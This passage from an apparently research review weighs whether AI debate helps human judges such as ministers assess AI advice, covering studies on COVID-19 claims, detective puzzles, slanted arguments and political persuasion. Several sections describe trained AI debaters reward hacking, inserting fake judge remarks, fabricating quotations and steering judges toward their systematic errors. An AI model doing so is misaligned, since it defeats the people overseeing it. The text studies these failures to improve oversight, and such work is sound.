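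A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the same discussion that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree and neither model had to deceive anyone. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They had chosen these rules after less successful attempts. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either. Judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both participants were wrong. The later gains are real on these tasks, but the conditions that explain them come from a handful of model pairs, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for people.

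### Evidence a judge can read but not evaluate

A health minister can have the full text of an epidemic model, including the equations, and still not know whether the model is any good. A rival adviser has no hidden text to reveal, so the accuracy gains from hidden stories are weak evidence about this case. In a closer test, AI models debated about computer code in front of people who had never programmed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review of safety research, describes the findings of this 2024 work by David Rein as mostly negative. It also cites an earlier suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges with a minimum level of ability. The weakest AI judges seem to have fallen below that level.

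The minister may still benefit from a critic, depending on what the critic says. In the programming tests, a critic could name an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through that one case. The critic of an epidemic model could enter last winter's figures and show that the model predicts twice as many hospital admissions as there were. A minister can understand that without following the equations. If the critic says instead that the model wrongly treats people's contacts as independent, the minister has to take somebody's word for whether this matters. Some important flaws can only be described in technical terms like these, and they take time to explain. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of criticisms in 2026 to stop a critic exploiting the judge, but they recognized that the limit also kept it from explaining subtle errors fully.

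A successful criticism also leaves the minister without a forecast. In the programming tests, a judge who rejected a faulty solution was counted as correct and did not have to write a better program. The minister still has to decide how many hospital beds to pay for, and an adviser who is good at finding faults in other people's models may not have a better model.

If the minister can't check an objection, siding with the critic means trusting the critic over the modeller. That is sensible if the critic is better at spotting errors. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A ministry could collect 40 old forecasts, half of them with errors that came to light later, and have the critic and the minister's own staff assess them separately. It could then give the staff the critic's comments,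 including its objections to sound forecasts, and count how often they notice that the critic is wrong.

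## Factual claims put to judges who already hold a view

A minister who hears advisers argue about an epidemic has usually formed an opinion before they start. Most judges in the earlier experiments had none, because they had no reason to hold a view on questions such as what a Soviet agent in an old spy story wanted. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a judge who already believes something false might go on believing it however well the honest debater argues. Two later studies tested this with disputed facts about the real world. Both used AI debaters and an answer key, and both asked people what they believed before and after the arguments.

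### Sixty-eight judges and COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection whose makers had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. From 650 people recruited online, the researchers chose 34 who agreed with the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it.

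In each session, the judge said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, in which either two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debated each other or a single copy defended an answer chosen at random. The judge could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite. A session took about 11 minutes.

Judge accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The final ten-point difference is the same size as the gains that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had found when judges could not see the story. But each judge took part in many sessions, so these results are less certain than if 896 different people had each judged one claim.

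Debate helped both groups about equally, raising mainstream judges' scores from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics' scores from 62.0% to 69.0%. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' scores from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' scores from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final scores were therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics.

The 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and it overstates the benefit of debate because the sceptics were already 2.7 points more accurate in the debate sessions before the arguments began. Debate raised their accuracy by 7.0 points and consultancy raised it by 5.0, a difference of two points. There is also no firm evidence that debate has a bigger advantage for mainstream judges than for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues tested for this directly, using a model that allowed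 for differences between individual judges, and found a p-value of 0.13.

Dividing the consultancies by whether the consultant was defending the right answer helps explain the difference. The last two rows of this table combine figures that Rahman and colleagues reported separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.

| Judges right at the end | Mainstream | Sceptical | All |
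|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| Consultancy | 56% | 64% | 60% |
| Consultant defended the right answer | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Consultant defended the wrong answer | 29% | 47% | 37% |

Both groups did well when the consultant was right, but when the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up with the wrong answer 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. People who distrust official accounts of a virus may also distrust a confident AI system, which would help them whenever the system is wrong. Rahman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

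The table also shows how much debate's advantage depends on the coin toss. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right more often, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant who was right 95% of the time, judges would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. If they simply followed the consultant's advice, they would be right 95% of the time.

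### Keeping a right answer

Among mainstream judges, debate beat consultancy almost entirely by causing fewer mistakes rather than by correcting more. Judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 13% of the time after debate and 36% of the time after consultancy (8.6% of all mainstream judges' debates and 22.9% of all their consultancies). Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 43% of the time after debate and 42% after consultancy.

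A consultant defending the wrong answer changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had started with the right one, and of 61% of the mainstream judges in that group. This happened even though the judges could ask questions and knew they were talking to an AI system that had been, or might have been, assigned a side.

The 42% correction rate in consultancy is an average of two situations. Mainstream judges whose initial answer was wrong switched 78% of the time when the consultant argued against that answer, but only 9% of the time when the consultant supported it. An honest adviser working alone therefore corrected many more mistakes than a debate did, since in a debate someone always defends the judge's mistake.

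Having an opposing debater protected unsure judges more than confident ones. Among judges who started with the right answer but confidence below 40, 12% abandoned that answer in a debate and 41% in a consultancy. Among those who started above 70, the figures were 13% and 27%. Two AI models rated the persuasion techniques in the transcripts and found that debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence, which they used in about two-thirds of cases, compared with roughly half for consultants. Both rarely appealed to emotion.

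Judges who had heard a debate also had a better idea of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and slightly worse than they did after debate. A judge with 70% accuracy who always said 70% would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident in both cases, mostly when they reported confidence above 80.

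### A sceptic is not always wrong

The study was designed to test judges with strong prior beliefs, but those beliefs had little effect on how often judges were right at the start. Sceptics began at about 61% accuracy and mainstream judges at about 64%. One reason is that the claims were narrow. A firm believer in masks might wrongly reject the true claim about cloth masks because it sounds like an attack on masks in general, while a sceptic might accept it for the same reason.

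A health minister could make the same mistake. The minister may correctly believe that masks reduce infection and therefore dismiss an adviser who says the cloth masks in the warehouse are much worse than surgical ones. Debate seems useful here because the dispute is about a specific fact and the minister's general view need not change. But the study is weaker evidence that debate would help someone whose general view is false and leads directly to the wrong answer.

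In the preprint, people judged only claims about COVID-19, and only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. For the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Rahman and colleagues had people judge the climate claims too. They give debate's advantage over consultancy as 4% to 10% across the two subjects, whereas the preprint gave 10% for COVID-19 alone. The COVID-19 figures are otherwise the same, so the lower end of the range presumably comes from climate change. The ten-point gain therefore looks less like a result researchers can expect wherever they test debate.

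### Ten technologies that few people know

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions but could have false ones. Their ten topics included supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life, meaning biological molecules built as mirror images of natural ones. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

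Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that people have, or have not, developed aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific ones. In that example, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The researchers wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general belief. Across all the experiments with people, 67% of first answers matched the judge's general belief.

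The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. They wrote at the same time for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British and French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other debater argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Judges had to decide without looking anything up. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments in the COVID-19 study. The five experiments included 507 people.

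The 92 judges in the main debate experiment improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, after a correction for the number of tests). The 80 judges in the consultancy experiment went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% is odd, because guessing between two answers should give about 50%. It partly results from how the researchers built the questions and the sample. They wanted about half the judges to hold the false general belief, and the 45 who did were right on only 20% of the specific questions. For the average to reach 50%, the other 47 would have needed to be right about 79% of the time. They were right 62% of the time, because a person can know that supersonic aircraft exist without knowing what American policy was in the 1970s.

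The rest may be due to chance differences in who took part. In the other four experiments, judges began between 50% and 52%, even though the researchers had recruited them in the same way. The debate group therefore had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

Some of the improvement may not have been due to the arguments. If people who are unsure simply guess again, a group that starts at 41% accuracy will drift towards 50%. The final 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 coin flips would land at least that far from an even split about one time in six.

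The direction in which judges switched is better evidence that the debates worked. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) changed to the right one, while four of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. Judges who were only guessing again would have switched at about the same rate in both directions. The rates were similar in consultancy, where 41% of wrong answers became right and 44% of right answers became wrong.

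These proportions resemble those for the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study. In both cases, among judges who started out wrong, consultancy corrected at least about as large a share as debate did, but it also led judges to abandon many more right answers. The results are similar even though the studies used different AI models and very different subjects.

### Debate against consultancy, compared directly

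A significant gain in one group and no gain in another do not prove that the groups differ. At the end of the experiment, 53 of 92 judges were right after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. This difference in final accuracy is not statistically significant (p is about 0.28 by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small groups).

Comparing the change in each judge's accuracy gives a stronger result. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy (p ≈ 0.03 for the difference, by an approximate test). But the test does not correct for the study's other comparisons, and the debate group's low starting accuracy helped produce the difference. There is fairly good evidence that debate improved these judges' answers. The evidence that it beat consultancy is suggestive, and the COVID-19 results make it more convincing.

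The clearest difference was in confidence. After consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, although fewer than half of them were right. After debate, it rose from 58 to 68, and 58% were right. A consultant who makes a leader more confident without improving their answers is a serious danger, because the leader may act on that confidence.

Confidence after a debate still helped predict whether a judge was right. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges from the debate and group discussion experiments, accuracy was 61% for all judgments, 74% for those with confidence of at least 75, and 75% for those with at least 85. Only 28% of judgments had confidence of at least 85, so a leader who relied only on those would leave most questions undecided and still get a quarter of the others wrong. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges who were at least 75%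 confident were right 94% of the time.

AI judges without an assigned belief often knew the facts already, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

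### A false belief and the questions next to it

Leaders rarely get to debate every fact that matters to a decision, so it would help if a debate on one question corrected their answers to related ones. Carro and colleagues tested whether it does with another 89 people. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Somebody who had learned that supersonic airliners carried passengers should find a commercial flight more plausible.

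Judges were right on 50.6% of the specific questions before the debate and on 58.4% of the related questions after it, but the increase was not significant. The two figures also come from different questions, so some of the increase could be because the later questions were easier.

Carro and colleagues note that the 58.4% accuracy on related questions is almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the question they had heard debated, and take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the margin of error is wide enough that accuracy on related questions could be anywhere from about 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a debate changes what people think about a subject or only their answer to one question about it.

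The results by group are somewhat encouraging. Among judges who held the false general belief, accuracy rose from 31% before the debate to 48% on the related question afterwards, while accuracy among those who held the true belief went from 73% to 71%. A leader with a mistaken picture of a subject would need the kind of improvement seen in the first group, if it is real. This is weak evidence, though, because the study had only 48 people and used different questions before and after the debate.

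### Three judges and a vote

A head of government seldom judges alone, so Carro and colleagues also looked at panels. To study voting, they reused existing data. They took people from three of the experiments who had read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant.

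Much of the difference between the groups' 19-point increase and the smaller increase for individuals comes from the arithmetic of voting. The individual members of these groups improved by about 13 points. If each of three independent judges improves from 46% to 59% accuracy, the chance that at least two are right rises from 44% to 63%, because a majority vote makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right. The improvement in the experiment almost exactly matches this calculation.

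For a leader, accuracy after the debate matters more than how much the debate raised it. Voting raised accuracy from around 60% for individuals to 62.5% for groups, and weighting votes by confidence added two more correct groups out of 72. That gain is worth having if three people are available anyway. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, and before the debate it would have made that problem worse.

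In another experiment, group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. The 127 participants each read a debate, answered alone, and then joined an online discussion of three to ten minutes with other participants and a neutral coordinator. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, which was not significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Among people who had started with the false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48% through the discussion while average confidence rose from 63 to 68.

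People who instead talked with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Chance could easily explain that too. These discussions were short and the participants were strangers with no special knowledge to share, whereas a cabinet secretary and a treasury official may each know something the other does not. But the results give reason to be wary when everybody leaves a meeting more certain than when they arrived. A leader can find out whether the meeting supplied anything new by asking each person what changed their mind.

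### An adviser who is usually right

A coin toss decided which side the consultant would defend in both of these studies. Recchia and colleagues examined a situation closer to a leader's usual position. They reanalysed the earlier chatbot experiment, then ran two new experiments. They told participants that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always, and tested simple ways of helping them check its answers.

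None of the methods had an overall advantage. In one experiment, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI system was wrong. Since they were not more accurate overall, either this benefit must have been too rare to matter much or the extra arguments must have made them doubt some correct answers. Adding an opponent creates this trade-off whenever the original adviser is reliable.

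In the other experiment, participants became more confident in the AI system's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing view, is a plausible reason. Someone who has just read a convincing answer tends to search for the terms it used and stop after finding a page that agrees.

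This complicates an obvious remedy for the supersonic debate, which is to let the judge look up Concorde. A quick search would settle that dispute, because the honest debater had named an aircraft and a date that anybody could check. Searching for reasons why supersonic flight was not viable would help much less, since there are plenty of articles about noise, fuel costs and empty seats. An opponent can help by naming the fact to check, and the checker should preferably be someone who has not already made up their mind.

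### How often the judges were still wrong

After hearing both sides, judges were right about 70% of the COVID-19 claims and 58% of the technology questions. The confidence-weighted panels were right 65% of the time. All of these results are well below the 90% accuracy that Barnes and Christiano's team wanted and the 88% that people reached after AI debates about stories they could not read.

Unlike these judges, the story judges could see which quotations the software had verified, and most said they relied mainly on those. In the COVID-19 study, the AI systems had sources to cite, and the judges reached 70%. In the technology study, one debater could assert that an airliner had carried passengers and the other could deny it, and nothing showed the judge who was making things up. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that verification explains their results.

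Many judges also kept a false general belief after the debate. In the technology study, judges who began with a false belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most were still wrong after three rounds in which one debater had the facts on its side. Those who began with the true belief finished at 70%. The debate reduced the gap between the groups from 42 points to 26. The COVID-19 study had no such gap at the start, which is one reason its results look better for people with unusual views.

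The answer keys are also open to some doubt. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA, without having specialists check them. They marked as true the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but this depends heavily on what counts as an organ. A judge who knows that laboratories can print small pieces of tissue, but not a working heart for a transplant, could reasonably call the claim false. The COVID-19 claims had a firmer basis in published research, though findings about a new disease can change within a year.

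Even with a perfect answer key, accuracy on single facts would overstate how well a leader can judge a whole case. Suppose a decision to replace a country's stock of masks depends on three facts: how well the current masks work, how quickly the virus is spreading, and whether a supplier can deliver in time. If a debate gives the leader a 70% chance of being right on each, and the errors are independent, the leader has a 34% chance of being right on all three.

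## Detective puzzles and slanted arguments

Besides a judge's own beliefs, the way debaters write can cause mistakes, for example when they sound more expert than they are. Irving and colleagues had hoped that an honest opponent would make such tricks useless. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges still favour the side that uses them.

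### The same story, slanted both ways

The debates were about four short mysteries from a puzzle website, each with a known culprit. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave marks in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, is a clumsy guest in a baggy suit with large pockets.

One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, to retell the facts, make an argument and rebut the other side. They could interpret the facts as they liked but could not invent any. Judges read the debate but not the story.

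Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater picks one early fact and keeps measuring everything else against it.
- Fallacies, in which the debater relies on faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon, in which the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
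- Length, in which the debater says more and adds a second reason for the accusation.

With one plain debate and 16 slanted ones for each story, there were 68 debates in all.

The honest side had the slant in half of the rewrites and the dishonest side had it in the other half. This separates the influence of style from that of truth, which are usually mixed together. For example, an honest debater may write more because the truth takes longer to explain, so a judge who simply prefers long arguments could do well by accident. If judges respond only to the evidence, their accuracy should be the same whichever side has the slant. If the slant merely confuses them, their accuracy should fall in both cases. If the slant draws them to the side that has it, their accuracy should rise when that side is honest and fall when it is dishonest.

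### A shift of 8.6 points

The researchers recruited judges online and kept 369 after removing those who read too fast or could not say what the story was about. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit. Verdicts shifted towards the slanted side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest side had the slant and 43% when the dishonest side had it, and the 8.6-point shift is half of that gap.

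No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but only 72 to 76 people judged each style. With groups that small, the researchers would miss a true effect of 8.6 points about two times in three. The results therefore don't show which styles work, or whether some work better than others.

The estimate for length is also hard to interpret, because the longer version contained more evidence. One judge who chose the wrong side after reading a longer case against the colonel mentioned his "baggy suit with large pockets". The suit was the second reason the researchers had prepared against him, so the judge may have responded to the extra clue rather than the extra length. The other three styles average about eight points, so the overall result does not depend on length alone.

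Slanted arguments changed who won, but a more basic problem is that judges got only 37 of the 72 verdicts on plain debates right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but each story used only one order, so the two stories in which the honest side went first may just have been easier. Votes by the website's readers, who had the full mysteries, suggest those stories weren't easier. Among readers who accused one of the same two suspects, an average of 68% chose the culprit in those two stories and 72% in the others. Speaking order is therefore a plausible explanation, though the experiment can't confirm it.

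### Who noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who had read a slanted debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of those who had read a slanted debate could name the slanted side, and 11% could name the style. Judges who said they were familiar with a particular style were no better at resisting it.

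The judges who named the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the slant may have protected them from it. But the judges were asked to name the slanted side after giving their verdicts, so the gap could also arise because people who have just rejected a debater's case are more inclined to call that debater biased.

These judges were also no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51% for the others. The honest side had the slanted argument half the time, so a judge who discounts slanted arguments will reject true ones as readily as false ones. Similarly, a minister who distrusts anyone who uses jargon will ignore some engineers who are right.

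Of the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, nine had relied on a contradiction in somebody's account, and all nine were right. Eight of them had read slanted debates, and only two of those eight sided with the slanted debater, compared with 63% of the others. Looking for contradictions is sensible advice, but this is weak evidence for it because all nine had judged the same story, the easiest of the four.

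Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, where the physical clue happened to point to the culprit. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than those who didn't. They were also no less likely to side with the slanted debater.

A leader also could not have used a judge's confidence to decide which of these verdicts to trust. Of the 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven on a scale from one to seven, fewer than half were right.

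### How far the result carries

Liu and colleagues screened the slanted debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the slanted side and none switched away from it. They had the rest rewritten. In a story about a stolen trophy, five of the six models identified the culprit in the plain debate, and none did after one of the jargon rewrites. Across all the slanted debates, the models were right 78% of the time when the honest side had the slant and 28% when the dishonest side did. That gap is much larger than the one for people, but selecting debates by these same verdicts exaggerates it.

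The 8.6 points are therefore closer to an estimate of what a debater could achieve by testing arguments on AI readers before using them on a person, rather than an estimate of what ordinary jargon or padding does. Such testing is cheap, and Khan and colleagues' debaters picked their arguments in much the same way.

Other features of the design may have made the slant more effective than it would be in a real debate. The researchers left the opponent's statements unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent never replied to the slanted wording. Nobody told the judge, for example, that a debater had ignored a third explanation, even though exposing such mistakes is the main purpose of having an opponent. The debaters also followed a plan that set out the role of each sentence, which left an honest debater little room to adapt.

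A real debater could do more than the AI models in this experiment. The researchers told the models which style to use and did not tailor the arguments to individual judges. An AI system that had practised on a particular leader might find something that works better on that person than jargon does. Four stories are also too few to show how the effect varies between topics, and none was about science or policy.

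### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Slanting an argument to exploit the judge's weaknesses is a form of judge hacking. Kovařík and Carey wrote in 2019 that a debater might find such a weakness, or "bug," in the human judge. They also mentioned bribes and threats, which can work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable whenever a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards those errors. Suppose a judge would answer 99 out of 100 questions correctly, and a debate narrows to one of the 100. If that question is random, a dishonest debater has a 1% chance of benefiting from the judge's mistake. If the debater can steer the debate to the one question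 the judge gets wrong, the chance is 100%.

A good record on everyday questions therefore offers little protection. A post from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes this point about trained debaters, who may ask people questions quite unlike those people normally answer. It proposes letting the critic overrule the human judge on a small share of questions. The other debater can then win only with a case that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on that many questions. The remedies for obfuscated arguments rest on the same idea.

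In the comments on the post, a reader asked how anyone could measure the share of questions that people get wrong if nobody has an answer key. One suggestion was to compare their answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. That would catch careless errors but miss mistakes that the experts share.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests that moral and emotional biases probably cause fewer errors in AI research than elsewhere. Debates about public policy give a debater many more chances to exploit these biases.

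### Why a jury may or may not help

Voudouris's partial remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury, because a trick that fools one person may not fool others. But a jury, like any panel that votes, can magnify a mistake its members share.

The detective stories show that a majority vote can be either more or less accurate than the individual judges. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the missing quarterback. If nine independent judges with that accuracy voted, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. Only 29% were right about the missing briefcase, and a majority of nine such judges would be right about 9% of the time. The people in this study lived in 35 countries, yet most of those who explained their verdict on the briefcase made the same mistake. A jury needs people who make different mistakes on the question at hand, and different backgrounds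 do not guarantee that.

Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata developed the argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues describe as an urgent call for solutions. Besides the votes and discussions among people, Carro and colleagues studied which judges change their answers when a panel talks before deciding. When the panel lacked diversity, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

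### Debaters who learn from the verdicts

Training can produce the trick without anyone designing it, because the judge's verdicts reinforce whatever persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues observed this in 2026 experiments where a weaker AI model judged how another model, Alice, solved mathematics problems with checkable answers.

Without an opponent, Alice learned reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task well. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began adding remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

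The researchers then added a critic, Bob, who received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near that level as training continued. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. This stability without the answer key matters more than the two extra points, because nobody would otherwise know when to stop training.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported in a plain-language account that, even with a word limit, he wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Against a deliberately weakened judge, he made up quotations. The researchers think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. They also discuss similar experiments by Wells and colleagues from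 the same year, in which Alice's counterpart also became more accurate, but the critic won with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they discard his arguments after training and keep only Alice's solutions. A leader who listens to two advisers can't do this, because Bob's arguments are part of the advice. The evidence also comes from an AI judge and problems with definite answers. The researchers warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to recognize in subjects without objective answers.

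### When the flaw is in plain sight

Judge hacking differs from obfuscation, in which neither debater can find the bad step. When a debater hacks the judge, the flaw is visible, or the opponent has pointed it out, but the judge gives it too little weight. In the necklace debates, the heel marks were in plain view, but some judges found the point about the colonel's pockets more convincing.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest AI judge had got wrong, and found the same kind of failure without any deliberate trick. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In 2026 they used the answer key to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

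A more careful judge can correct this kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts and competitive debating by asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. They have not yet tested this. A leader could also ask a neutral official to rewrite both cases in plain words and at equal length. That would remove jargon and padding, but probably not fallacies.

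The adviser who lost the argument can help the leader work out which problem they have. If the adviser can name a specific mistake, someone neutral should check it. If the adviser can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, a more careful judge won't help much, and the leader needs evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed argument.

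## Political questions without an answer key

Each of the detective stories had a culprit, so Liu and colleagues could count how often judges chose the right suspect. Nobody could do the same for a debate about whether a country should adopt a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Two people could agree about what the payments would cost and how many people would stop working, and still disagree about whether the policy was worth having.

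When a political question has no answer key, researchers most often ask people how much they support a policy before and after hearing arguments. They can also ask who won, check whether the debaters' factual claims were accurate, or see whether judges who start on opposite sides end up closer together.

Opinion change, votes for the winner, the truth of individual claims and agreement among judges are not measures of judge accuracy. Suppose an audience's support for a basic income rises from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale. The change alone is not enough to tell whether the audience moved towards the truth, because that depends on whether the policy is a good one. Votes for the winner depend on the debaters' skill as well as their case. A speech can mislead even if every claim in it is true, and judges who agree may have made the same mistake.

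*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a substitute for an answer key. In these polls, a cross-section of the public answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings and discussing an issue. The researchers had people talk to one of six AI models about one of 12 policy topics, then checked whether their opinions changed in the same way as in earlier polls. This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot pushes people toward opinions they would not have reached through careful discussion. But the people in the polls could have been wrong, and a chatbot could lead somebody to the same opinion for worse reasons.

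Opinion change is also an uncertain guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to AI models that tried to get them to sign real petitions or give money. The conversations had sizable effects on behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, that work also found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at producing political action.

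### One persuader and one listener

The contest between AI systems and elite debaters was part of a larger project by Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the three experiments on political opinion, each listener rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

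| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Every group except the random members of the public competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000, which went to its top four. The debaters also chose the proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, and the canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even so, the researchers found no individual who was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems. Among listeners who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after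 talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' lead on political opinion depended on how much they wrote and how fast. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the AI systems wrote at human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters, who had practised against an AI, fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were also fell, almost twice as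 far as their ratings of how well the persuader had understood them.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, and found that the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Other factors probably matter too, since the published figures show that the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many checkable claims, between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and replied later, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

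Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If a leader felt well informed after such a conversation, that feeling would be weak evidence that the information was right.

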